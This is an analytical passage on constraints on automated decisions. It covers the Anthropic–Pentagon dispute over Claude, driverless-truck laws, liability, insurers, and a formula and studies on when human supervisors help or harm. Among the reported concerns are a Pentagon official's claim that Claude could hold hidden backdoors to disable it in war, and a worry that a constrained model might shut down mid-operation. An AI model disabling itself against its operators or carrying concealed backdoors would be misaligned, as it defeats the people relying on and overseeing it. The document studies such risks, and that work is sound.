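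No law or regulator required this. PACCAR had influence because Aurora needed its trucks. Unions, insurers and passengers can limit a machine in a similar way, by withholding their labour, cover or business. How well this works depends mostly on whether the machine's owner can get the same thing elsewhere.

### What Anthropic refused to sell

The Pentagon met a supplier's limit in its dispute with the AI company Anthropic. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Military users could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The terms prohibited its use for lethal autonomous warfare and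 mass surveillance of Americans.

These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see what the military asked Claude to do, so it might never have found out if an officer had connected Claude to a weapon. It also couldn't alter or switch off a model it had delivered. According to Courthouse News, the company's lawyer told judges in May 2026 that the restriction on autonomous warfare could not yet be built into the model.

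On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" terms into every department contract for AI services. Under those terms, limits on autonomous weapons would come only from statutes, the law of war and the department's own directive.

Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the department had other vendors who "would never hold any veto power" over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, which shuts a company out of sensitive defence systems, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused a day before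 the deadline, pointing out that Hegseth's threats treated Claude as both essential and a danger to national security.

### Present reliability or principle

Amodei (2026) gave his reasons in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (the Pentagon's new name for itself). He opposed mass domestic surveillance on principle, as incompatible with democratic values. He objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly on grounds of reliability. They "may prove critical for our national defense", he wrote, but today's leading models were "simply not reliable enough" to power them, and the necessary guardrails didn't exist yet. He had also offered to work with the Pentagon on making the models more reliable, which suggests he didn't want a permanent ban.

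So Anthropic's limit on weapons depends on performance, unlike the Red Cross's proposed ban on weapons that target people. However, in his statement Amodei named no error rate or test that would lift the limit, so Anthropic alone would have decided when Claude was good enough. Europe's aviation regulator, by contrast, has announced the standard it would apply to flying with one pilot. Anthropic also told the court that giving up its usage limits would "contradict our deeply held values", which sounds more like principle, although that statement covered surveillance as well.

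Hegseth doesn't appear to have argued that Claude was ready to choose targets. The two men disagreed about who should make that judgment.

### The case for leaving it to elected government

President Trump wrote that decisions about how the military fights belong to the commander-in-chief and the leaders he appoints. Hegseth objected to "unelected tech executives" deciding the fate of the armed forces. Both posts were full of insults, but the argument behind them is serious. Voters can remove a president and Congress can cut the Pentagon's budget, but neither voters nor Congress choose who runs Anthropic. If every supplier of engines, radios and software set its own rules of war, a commander would need to check dozens of them before an attack, and the rules could change whenever a supplier changed owners.

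Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, had a more practical complaint. He said that at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders expected the military to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the two prohibitions. A commander facing a missile attack can't wait for a company to answer the phone. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the case in San Francisco, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operational decisions.

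Michael also cited an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor about Claude's part in a military operation. Anthropic gave the court media reports linking those questions to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Amodei later told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use of Claude. Even so, it's easy to see why a general would worry about what the company might do next time.

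This democratic argument is convincing about who should write the rules for the armed forces, but it doesn't show that a company must sell them a product for a use the company considers unsafe. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier. The argument would also be stronger if elected legislators had set the limits on autonomous weapons, but Congress has left most of them to the Pentagon. The Pentagon therefore largely decides for itself what "any lawful use" includes.

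### Two laws and two results

On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic, even on civilian work. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. In early March Hegseth formally labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged the labels in two courts.

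| | San Francisco | Washington |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Law | A defence procurement law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Risk covered | An adversary may sabotage or subvert a system | Any person may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
| Early ruling | 26 March: the judge blocked the label for the time being | 8 April: the judges declined to suspend the label |
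| Main ruling | 27 August: the label was unlawful | 25 September: the label was lawful, by two votes to one |

In August Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. Michael had warned in his risk assessment that Anthropic could use hidden "backdoors" to disable Claude during a war. By the time of the ruling, the government had largely dropped that claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin also noted that Michael had emailed Amodei about a contract on 4 March, just after the designation, saying "we are very close here". She left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier, which nobody disputed.

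The Washington judges were applying a broader law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority held that the law requires no bad motive, and that the risk "turns on what Anthropic does, not why". Anthropic argued that it had no kill switch. The judges answered that the company shapes each new version of Claude through training, and that the Pentagon can't keep using an old version forever. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), they took seriously Hegseth's warning that an overly constrained model might shut down during an operation.

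That worry is reasonable, because testers can't examine everything a large model might do. But the same worry applies to any company that retrains its models, including those that accepted the Pentagon's terms. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought the law was aimed at deception and sabotage and didn't cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". If the majority's reading stands, a supplier that openly refuses one military use could lose all its military work.

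The label at issue in the Washington case remains in force for now. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear it, because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. In August, Axios expected the government to appeal against Lin's decision (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*).

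### New terms for every supplier

Trump's June memorandum, NSPM-11, applied similar demands to the whole industry. Nguyen and Horowitz describe them in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Agencies must end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit the government's use of their technology. Companies must not be able to disable, degrade or materially modify a system in the field without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also bring in several competing suppliers quickly, so that none becomes indispensable.

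The ban on kill switches is easy to defend, because a vendor with one could turn off a missile-warning system during a billing dispute. The ban wouldn't have affected Anthropic, which said it had no such switch. The rule on ending contracts goes much further, because it penalises a company for stating in advance what its product can't safely do. The word "repeatedly" may leave room for a single restriction, but few companies will want to test that. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, thinks the memorandum leaves open who has the authority to set the limits, and that Congress should set them.

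The Pentagon has meanwhile found other suppliers. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, Vincent (2026) reported Michael's estimate that about 90% of the move was complete by 10 September, with the military using models from OpenAI and xAI. Michael said it had been a mistake to rely on a single model, whoever made it.

Anthropic's refusal changed which company's models the US military uses but had little direct effect on which decisions the military may automate. The effect would have been much greater if every leading developer had imposed the same limit. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but in their personal capacities. The refusal may have a larger indirect effect, since it helped prompt bills in Congress on human judgment over weapons.

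### Unions and the driver's seat

Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts can close their ports by striking. After a three-day strike in October 2024, their union won a contract that kept an existing ban on fully automated port equipment. The Teamsters, which represents many American truck drivers, can't use a strike to shut down a company whose trucks have no drivers, so it has lobbied for laws instead.

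The Teamsters union backed a 2023 California bill, AB 316, that would have required a trained "human safety operator" in any self-driving vehicle weighing 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) or more. Legislators could have considered removing the operator only after at least five years of testing and a report from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles on the technology's safety and its effect on trucking jobs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, saying that the department could already regulate heavy vehicles and that he would ask the state's labour agency to look at the effect on jobs. He vetoed a similar bill, AB 2286, a year later.

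At the time, the department didn't allow driverless testing of heavy trucks. In April 2025 it published draft rules that would replace the ban with permits, first for testing with a person aboard, then for testing without one, and finally for commercial use. A company would move through these stages based on its own test record. The vetoed bills also allowed for a change of policy, but it depended on politicians making a decision about the whole industry.

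Supporters of the bills made two arguments, the first about safety. A loaded truck can weigh 80,000 pounds, and a trained driver can deal with a burst tyre, a police officer's hand signals or a load that has shifted. Companies answered that their trucks don't get tired, drunk or distracted. Test results could settle much of this disagreement, and might show that a person helps on some routes but not on others.

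The other argument was about jobs. Teamsters officials put the number of commercial truck drivers in California at about 200,000. The companies replied that driverless trucks would lower freight costs and fill jobs that are hard to recruit for, and that developers would move to states such as Texas. Even an excellent safety record would not address the drivers' concern, because the better the trucks drive, the sooner drivers lose their jobs. The concern is legitimate, but requiring a human operator is an expensive way to address it. The requirement would raise freight prices to pay someone to sit in a truck that might not need them, when the state could spend the money on retraining or income for drivers who lose their jobs. Combining the two arguments in one bill also made it harder to tell what evidence would satisfy its supporters.

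Similar proposals have continued to appear:

- AB 33, a third California bill, would have barred driverless vehicles from delivering goods to homes and businesses without a safety operator aboard.
- In Boston, city councillors proposed in 2025 to require a human safety operator in self-driving vehicles and to study their effects, with strong support from the local Teamsters.
- In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed in January 2026 to allow limited robotaxi services outside New York City. She withdrew the plan in February because it lacked support in the legislature.

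The industry lobbies too. The AMERICA DRIVES Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2025, would let self-driving trucks cross state lines with nobody aboard. Such a federal law could undo what the unions have won in the states.

### Who pays for a mistake

A company may keep a person in control because the person makes the system safer, or because the person will take the blame. An invented case shows how liability rules affect this choice.

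Suppose that software reading scans at a hospital makes ten harmful mistakes a year when it works alone. A doctor who checked its results would catch two of them. Each remaining mistake costs $1 million in compensation, and the doctor's time costs the hospital $1 million a year. The annual costs, in millions of dollars, depend on who has to pay for mistakes:

| Who pays for mistakes | Hospital's cost without and with the doctor | Maker's cost without and with the doctor | Who wants the doctor |
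| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The hospital | 10 and 9 | 0 and 0 | The hospital |
| The software's maker | 0 and 1 | 10 and 8 | The maker |
| The maker if nobody checked, otherwise the hospital | 0 and 9 | 10 and 0 | The maker, strongly |

The software and the doctor are equally good in every row. When the cost moves from the hospital to the maker, the hospital loses its reason to pay for the doctor and the maker gains a reason to want one. The doctor saves the maker $2 million and costs the hospital only $1 million, so the maker could still offer a discount to any hospital that keeps a doctor checking.

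The last row is more worrying. The doctor's presence moves the whole bill to the hospital, so the maker would want the doctor there even if the doctor caught nothing. The maker would still want the checks if they raised the number of mistakes to 11, whereas in the first two rows, whoever pays would want the doctor to stop. A rule that charges the same party whether or not anyone was checking gives that party a good reason to find out if the checks help.

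The maker of IDx-DR, the eye test that no doctor reads, accepts liability for its results, which resembles the second row. Cars that need constant supervision have been closer to the third row. In August 2025 a Florida jury considered a fatal 2019 crash in which a driver using Tesla's Autopilot system had reached for a dropped phone. The jury blamed the driver for two-thirds of the harm and Tesla for one-third, and ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, most of it as punishment. Verdicts like this reduce the legal protection a maker gets from having a human supervise the machine.

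Military suppliers face much less of this pressure. Under a 1988 US Supreme Court decision, *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a supplier generally isn't liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned of dangers it knew about. A company that makes an autonomous weapon to the Pentagon's specifications therefore has little financial reason to insist on a human operator. It may have other reasons, such as its reputation or its staff's opinions.

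### What insurers will cover

Insurers put a price on these risks. California requires companies that test self-driving vehicles to show that they could pay $5 million in damages, through insurance, a bond or their own funds. A small company that no insurer will cover may therefore be unable to test, even though a large one could use its own money. In theory, an insurer could also charge less for a self-driving truck with a safety operator until it had enough claims data to judge the truck's risk without one.

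In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that the insurers AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude claims involving AI from some business policies. A clinic with such an exclusion could still use an AI system without a doctor, but it would have to pay for any mistakes itself, which may deter it as much as a ban would.

Limits set by insurers respond to a machine's performance more readily than most laws do, because an insurer that overestimates the danger will lose customers to a competitor that judges it better. But premiums reflect only the harm that someone can successfully claim for, so they don't rise when a machine shoots an enemy soldier who is surrendering.

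### What the public will accept

Opinion surveys have found widespread discomfort with machines making decisions of this kind, though the questions differ too much for a close comparison.

| Survey | People asked | Question | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reuters/Ipsos, August 2025 | 4,446 US adults | Should the government use AI to determine the target of a military strike? | 48% never; 24% should allow it |
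| Ipsos, late 2020 | About 19,000 adults in 28 countries | How do you feel about using weapons in war that select and attack targets without human intervention? | 61% opposed; 21% in favour |
| Pew Research Center, November 2021 | 10,260 US adults | Would widespread use of driverless cars be good or bad for society? | 44% bad; 26% good |
| Pew Research Center, December 2022 | 11,004 US adults | How would you feel if your healthcare provider relied on AI to diagnose disease and recommend treatment? | 60% uncomfortable; 39% comfortable |

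(The questions are paraphrased.) A campaign against autonomous weapons commissioned the 28-country survey, whose question stressed the lack of human intervention. The Reuters/Ipsos question didn't specify whether a person would approve the strike, so some of the 48% may also object to software that only suggests targets. Three of the four surveys are several years old, and people have used AI a lot since then.

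None of these questions gave people any information about how well the machine performed. In Pew's medical survey, only 27% thought AI would lead to more mistakes by healthcare providers. Since 60% were uncomfortable with their own provider relying on it, at least

60% − 27% = 33%

were uncomfortable without expecting more mistakes. Better accuracy might not reassure these people much. They may care more about having a doctor who listens to them, or someone to complain to.

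Surveys are also a poor guide to what people do once they can try a machine. In early 2025 the American Automobile Association found that only 13% of US drivers would trust a self-driving vehicle, up from 9% the year before, while 61% were afraid of one. That spring Waymo's driverless taxis were giving more than 250,000 paid rides a week. A taxi service can keep running with a minority of willing customers because everyone else can choose not to ride.

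People who dislike driverless cars still have to share the road with them, and some have attacked them. During protests in Los Angeles in June 2025, people set several Waymo cars on fire, and the company suspended service in the area. Most opponents act through politics instead, and New York's governor could not find enough votes for robotaxis.

Opinion on weapons may be less firm than the survey results suggest. In survey experiments for *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (2016), Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, gave groups of Americans different information about the circumstances. People were more willing to develop autonomous weapons if told that other countries or armed groups were developing them, and much more willing to use them if told that this would protect US troops. Support could therefore rise in wartime, when an army could tell the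 public both things.

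## When a human supervisor helps and when supervision does harm

Rules that require a person to supervise a machine are usually based on the assumption that the person will catch some of its mistakes. People do, but they also overrule machines that were right. As a machine improves, its supervisor has fewer errors to catch and more correct decisions to overrule by mistake, so a supervisor who would make a poor machine safer can make a good one more dangerous.

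### The break-even error rate

Suppose a machine gets a share e of its decisions wrong. A supervisor catches and corrects a share d of those errors, but also wrongly overrules a share f of the machine's correct decisions. The errors that remain are the ones the supervisor missed plus the ones the supervisor introduced:

joint error = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

Supervision reduces errors only if this is smaller than e. That happens when the errors caught, ed, outnumber the errors introduced, (1 − e)f. Rearranging gives the error rate above which a supervisor helps:

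e > f ÷ (d + f)

Take a radiologist who checks software that reads chest scans. Say the radiologist catches 60% of the software's errors and wrongly overrules 2% of its correct readings (both figures are invented). The threshold is

0.02 ÷ (0.6 + 0.02) ≈ 3.2%

| Software's error rate alone | Errors the radiologist misses | Errors the radiologist introduces | Joint error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
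| 5% | 2.0% | 1.9% | 3.9% |
| 1% | 0.4% | 2.0% | 2.4% |

The radiologist still catches most of the better software's errors, but also wrongly overrules so many of its correct results that the total number of errors more than doubles. The hospital might not notice, because staff remember the errors the radiologist caught, while a wrong overruling can look like ordinary caution.

The threshold depends only on the ratio of d to f, which is 30 to 1 here. A tired radiologist who intervenes half as often in both kinds of case has the same threshold, but does half as much good above it and half as much harm below it. A radiologist who approves everything has no effect on errors, but the hospital still pays their salary and patients may feel safer than they are.

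Delay should also count toward f, because when a machine has to wait for approval, a correct decision that takes effect too late may be as bad as one the supervisor rejected.

### When one mistake costs more than the other

The formula so far treats every error as equally bad. If missing a machine's error costs k times as much as wrongly overruling it, supervision is worth having when

e > f ÷ (kd + f)

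Consider an air strike on a building. If the supervisor misses an error, the strike may kill a family. If the supervisor wrongly cancels a lawful strike, the enemy gets away, and the commander may have another chance tomorrow. With k = 10 and the same supervisor as before, the threshold falls to

0.02 ÷ (10 × 0.6 + 0.02) ≈ 0.33%

For emergency braking, the costs usually run the other way. A needless stop mostly jolts the passengers, though a car behind may hit them, while a driver who wrongly cancels a correct stop runs into the lorry ahead. If a missed error costs only a tenth as much as a wrong overruling, the threshold is

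0.02 ÷ (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.02) = 25%

The driver's veto would then be worth having only if more than a quarter of the car's emergency stops were mistakes. So a veto over a strike can still help long after a veto over braking has become harmful, even if the machines and supervisors are equally good.

Other weapons can have a different balance of risks from the air strike. If the Bullfrog turret is defending a vehicle against drones, wrongly refusing a shot could kill the crew, while wrongly allowing one might only destroy a friendly drone. The balance changes again if friendly aircraft with pilots are nearby. Somebody has to choose k, because it expresses how many escaped targets are worth one wrongly killed family, and experiments can't determine that.

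### People and AI deciding together

The largest body of evidence comes from experiments that compare people alone, AI alone and the two together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 such experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as an approval rule would require.

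The differences here are in Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two averages divided by the spread of the scores. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The second result depended on which of them was better alone. When people were better than the AI, the combination did better than either alone (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54).

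One experiment used the same design for different tasks, and the AI's accuracy was 73% in each. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55% and people working with the AI scored 69%. In identifying birds, people alone scored 81% and people working with the AI scored 90%.

The formula turns these scores into limits on d and f. In the bird task, the error rate fell from 27% for the AI alone to 10% with people, so people must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors, and more if they wrongly overruled any of its correct answers. In the review task, the error rate rose from 27% to 31%, so people must have wrongly overruled at least 5.5% of the AI's correct answers, and more if they corrected any of its errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at knowing when to trust it.

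*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) found the same pattern with generative AI. AI agents searched for papers, read them and extracted the results, with small checks by the researchers. Across 420 papers, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever performed better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a test of the AI by itself, so most of this research can't show whether a human supervisor is worth requiring.

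Both analyses cover a wide range of tasks, and many participants were students or online workers. Doctors and soldiers might do better.

### Doctors who see the machine's answer

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested 46 physicians working in dermatology. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then could change their answers after seeing an AI system's answers and cited sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, an apparent success for human approval.

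The study's counts also allow a comparison with the AI alone:

| | Physician's final answer right | Physician's final answer wrong | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI right | 577 | 67 | 644 |
| AI wrong | 31 | 61 | 92 |

The AI was wrong in 92 of 736 cases, or 12.5%. The physicians corrected 31 of those errors, so d was about 34%, and they ended up with a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 cases where the AI was right, so f was about 10%. The threshold is therefore

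0.104 ÷ (0.337 + 0.104) ≈ 24%

The AI's error rate was about half that. When a physician made the final decision, errors rose from 12.5% to 17.4%. Requiring these physicians' approval would therefore have been much better than having them work alone, but worse than having the AI work alone. Exam questions leave out things a doctor might notice in a real patient, so d could be higher in a clinic.

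The physicians were much more likely to give in to bad advice when a citation seemed to support it. Among those who had first answered correctly, only 2 of 25 switched to a wrong AI answer when no source seemed to support it, compared with 15 of 23 when one did. The numbers are small, but the difference is large, and it casts doubt on the hope that showing the machine's evidence will make people check it properly.

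Radiologists can be even easier to mislead. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the AI, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better with wrong suggestions, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

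In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether tumour cells made up more than a quarter of a tissue sample. They reversed their judgment to match the AI in 67 of 560 assessments, which corrected a mistake in 29 cases and introduced one in 38. Time pressure didn't make harmful reversals more common, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

Other trials have compared doctors using AI with the AI alone. In a 2024 trial with 50 physicians, those who could consult a language model scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74% for those who couldn't, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two later trials, from 2025 and 2026, in which AI improved doctors' performance but doctors with AI still didn't reliably beat AI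 alone.

A 2026 trial in lung pathology, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, had a more reassuring result. Pathologists' accuracy fell after they saw the AI's answer in only 32 of 5,264 observations (0.6%), partly because the AI was wrong in only 120 of the 5,264 (2.3%). But an AI that accurate is also hard to supervise. A pathologist who caught 60% of its errors would still do net harm if they wrongly overruled more than 1.4% of its correct answers.

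### Soldiers and the unknown aircraft

Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, and Kahn (2023) ran similar experiments on a military task in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether pictured aircraft were friendly or hostile, with seven or ten seconds for each. Most participants then received advice that was randomly right or wrong, which they were told came from an AI or a human analyst, and had a chance to change their answer.

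A little knowledge of AI seems to make people more likely to follow its advice than none, but people with the most background followed it least. The estimated chance that someone would switch after the AI's advice was 20% for people with the least background, peaked at 25%, and fell to 16% for those with the most. People who had done well in practice rounds also switched less. The study mainly measured deference, though, and switching can either correct a mistake or introduce one.

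In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) repeated the task with 236 cadets at the US Army's academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier study. When the AI was wrong, the estimated chance of switching to its answer was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. Cadets' trust also seemed better calibrated, because they switched almost twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, while the public hardly distinguished between tested and untested advisers.

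The cadets probably caught fewer than 92% of the AI's errors, because some of those who didn't switch had likely made the same error before the advice arrived. The study reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of all trials, a failure that psychologists call algorithm aversion. That figure is probably too high, because the number of trials analysed suggests that it includes people who already agreed with the AI and so had no reason to switch. The comparison between cadets and civilians is more useful than either group's score alone, although the civilians took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025.

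These experiments probably overstate how well supervisors catch errors. The AI was wrong in 30% of the later mammograms and about half of the aircraft, so participants had many more chances to learn that it made mistakes than someone supervising a machine that errs once a month. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when a machine was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. So d may fall as e falls. If the radiologist in the first example caught only 30% of errors and still wrongly overruled 2% of correct readings, the threshold would rise from 3.2% to 6.3%. In practice f would probably fall too, because people who stop checking the machine would also be less likely to overrule it when it is right.

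### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The US Army's Patriot air-defence system has a semi-automatic mode, with the operator in the loop, and an automatic mode, with the operator on the loop. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) traced the automatic mode to Safeguard, an earlier system meant to shoot down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower, where the sky is much more crowded. In the early 1990s Hawley, an Army psychologist, had warned against relying on automatic mode, but the Army was very pleased with it after the 1991 Gulf War.

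During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, a Patriot battery mistook a British Tornado returning to base in Kuwait for an anti-radar missile. The battery fired in self-defence and killed both crew members. The aircraft's electronic identification system had failed. According to the British defence ministry's findings, as reported by The Register (2004), the US troops were inexperienced and "heavily reliant on technology to make decisions".

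Commanders then tried to strengthen the human check by keeping the launchers on standby, so that the system could stay in automatic mode but couldn't fire until somebody made a launcher ready. About ten days later, interference between radars produced a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer only wanted to prepare, and either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. A launcher fired as soon as it was ready and destroyed a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. The new safeguard failed because it required the officer to understand, in a rush, what the system would do once a launcher was ready.

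US Patriot units carried out 11 engagements in that phase of the war. Nine were against enemy missiles and the other two were against these friendly aircraft, Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011) reported. The system's error rate depends on what one divides by:

per coalition flight: 2 ÷ 41,000 ≈ 0.005%

per engagement: 2 ÷ 11 ≈ 18%

The number of flights comes from a review by the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon. A supervisor with a veto over firing reviews engagements, not flights. The Patriot's error rate per engagement was 18%, so even a mediocre supervisor should help, although the rate per flight makes the system look far too reliable for a supervisor to improve. The Patriot's record is therefore a poor argument for removing the operator. The operators failed because the Army had given them little chance of catching an error.

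The Defense Science Board found that operators "were trained to trust the system's software". According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had spent 12 years training mainly against ballistic missiles and had lost some of the skills needed to keep track of aircraft. Batteries also had poor links to other radars, so an operator who doubted the screen had few ways to check it. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green point out in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) that in both cases the crews kept final authority over firing but still trusted the wrong signals.

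Trusting the machine more would have prevented the Vincennes from shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected that output. In the formula, the crew's mistake is one of the errors counted in f, whereas the Patriot crews had too low a d. Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) argues that the operators were only part of the cause in both cases, because the way the military bought and developed the software made such accidents more likely.

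### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, with an operator behind the wheel whose job was to watch the road and take over. It struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what happened:

| Time before impact | What happened |
| --- | --- |
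| 5.6 seconds | The car's sensors detected Herzberg. The software went on to classify her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and each time lost track of where she was heading |
| 1.2 seconds | The software recognised that a collision was imminent, but held back from braking for one second |
| 0.2 seconds | The car sounded an alert and began to slow down |

Uber had added the one-second delay to stop the car braking hard for false alarms. It had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving. In both cases, Uber relied on the operator to deal with real emergencies. In the formula, e is a property of the machine, but here having a supervisor helped the designers accept a machine that was worse at avoiding collisions.

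The operator was looking at a phone until about a second before impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, but also criticised Uber for doing too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. A few months earlier, Uber had cut the operators in each car from two to one. It had a camera pointing at the operator but rarely reviewed the recordings.

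Hawley recalls that after the Patriot shootdowns, an Army general asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Uber had given its operator a similar job. Almost anyone can watch a road for five minutes, but very few people can do it for months while a car drives itself well. A rule that only requires a person in the seat doesn't account for that difference.

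### Who absorbs the blame

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist of technology, named this arrangement in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that a person who works with a complex automated system can similarly absorb the blame for its failures, despite having only limited control. A moral crumple zone protects the technology and the company behind it at the operator's expense. One of her cases was Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and left the pilots in a confusing situation.

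Her argument fits the second Patriot shootdown well. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer who gave the order, because the officer hadn't aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought the recommendation was unwarranted and a product of hindsight, since the crews in both shootdowns had done what the Army trained them to do.

In the Tempe case, prosecutors decided in 2019 that there was no basis for charging Uber with a crime. The operator was charged with negligent homicide, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. This case fits Elish's argument less well than the Patriot case does, because an operator who keeps looking at a phone is at fault in a way that the Patriot officer wasn't, and could have prevented the death. But Uber designed the job and could have predicted that some operators would stop paying attention. Under the HAVEit principle,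 the operator should have been held responsible only for what a person in that seat could reliably do, and Uber for the rest.

### Green's case against mandatory oversight

Ben Green, a researcher on algorithms in government, took the criticism from individual accidents to the law itself. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies that called for people to oversee algorithms in some way. He made two objections:

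1. People mostly can't do what the policies ask of them. They struggle to judge when an algorithm is wrong, and telling them to use their discretion doesn't give them the ability.
2. The policies make it easier to adopt bad algorithms. An agency can answer complaints about a flawed system by pointing to the person who checks it, and can blame that person when the system fails.

Green proposed that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review that case before the agency went ahead. Without evidence that the supervisor made a difference, the agency couldn't count the supervisor as a safeguard. Green wasn't arguing, though, that machines should decide alone.

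Green was writing about governments' use of algorithms for decisions such as whether to release a defendant before trial, and his results don't necessarily apply to a cockpit or a gun turret. Accuracy also isn't the only reason for oversight. The dignity argument about weapons, for example, would hold whatever the values of d and f. But when a law requires oversight for the sake of safety, as Article 14 of the EU's AI Act does, its justification depends on a factual claim, and Green is right to ask for evidence. Article 14 doesn't set a minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch.

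### Can supervision be repaired?

The usual reply to Green and Elish is that bad supervision caused these failures, and that better training, more time and better interfaces can fix it. Some evidence supports this. The West Point cadets, who receive training in AI and military decisions, followed wrong advice less than half as often as civilians, though other differences between the groups may explain some of the gap.

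Training alone doesn't seem to be enough to keep doctors from being misled by faulty AI advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half of them received advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases. They scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, while the doctors who received advice without these errors scored 85%.

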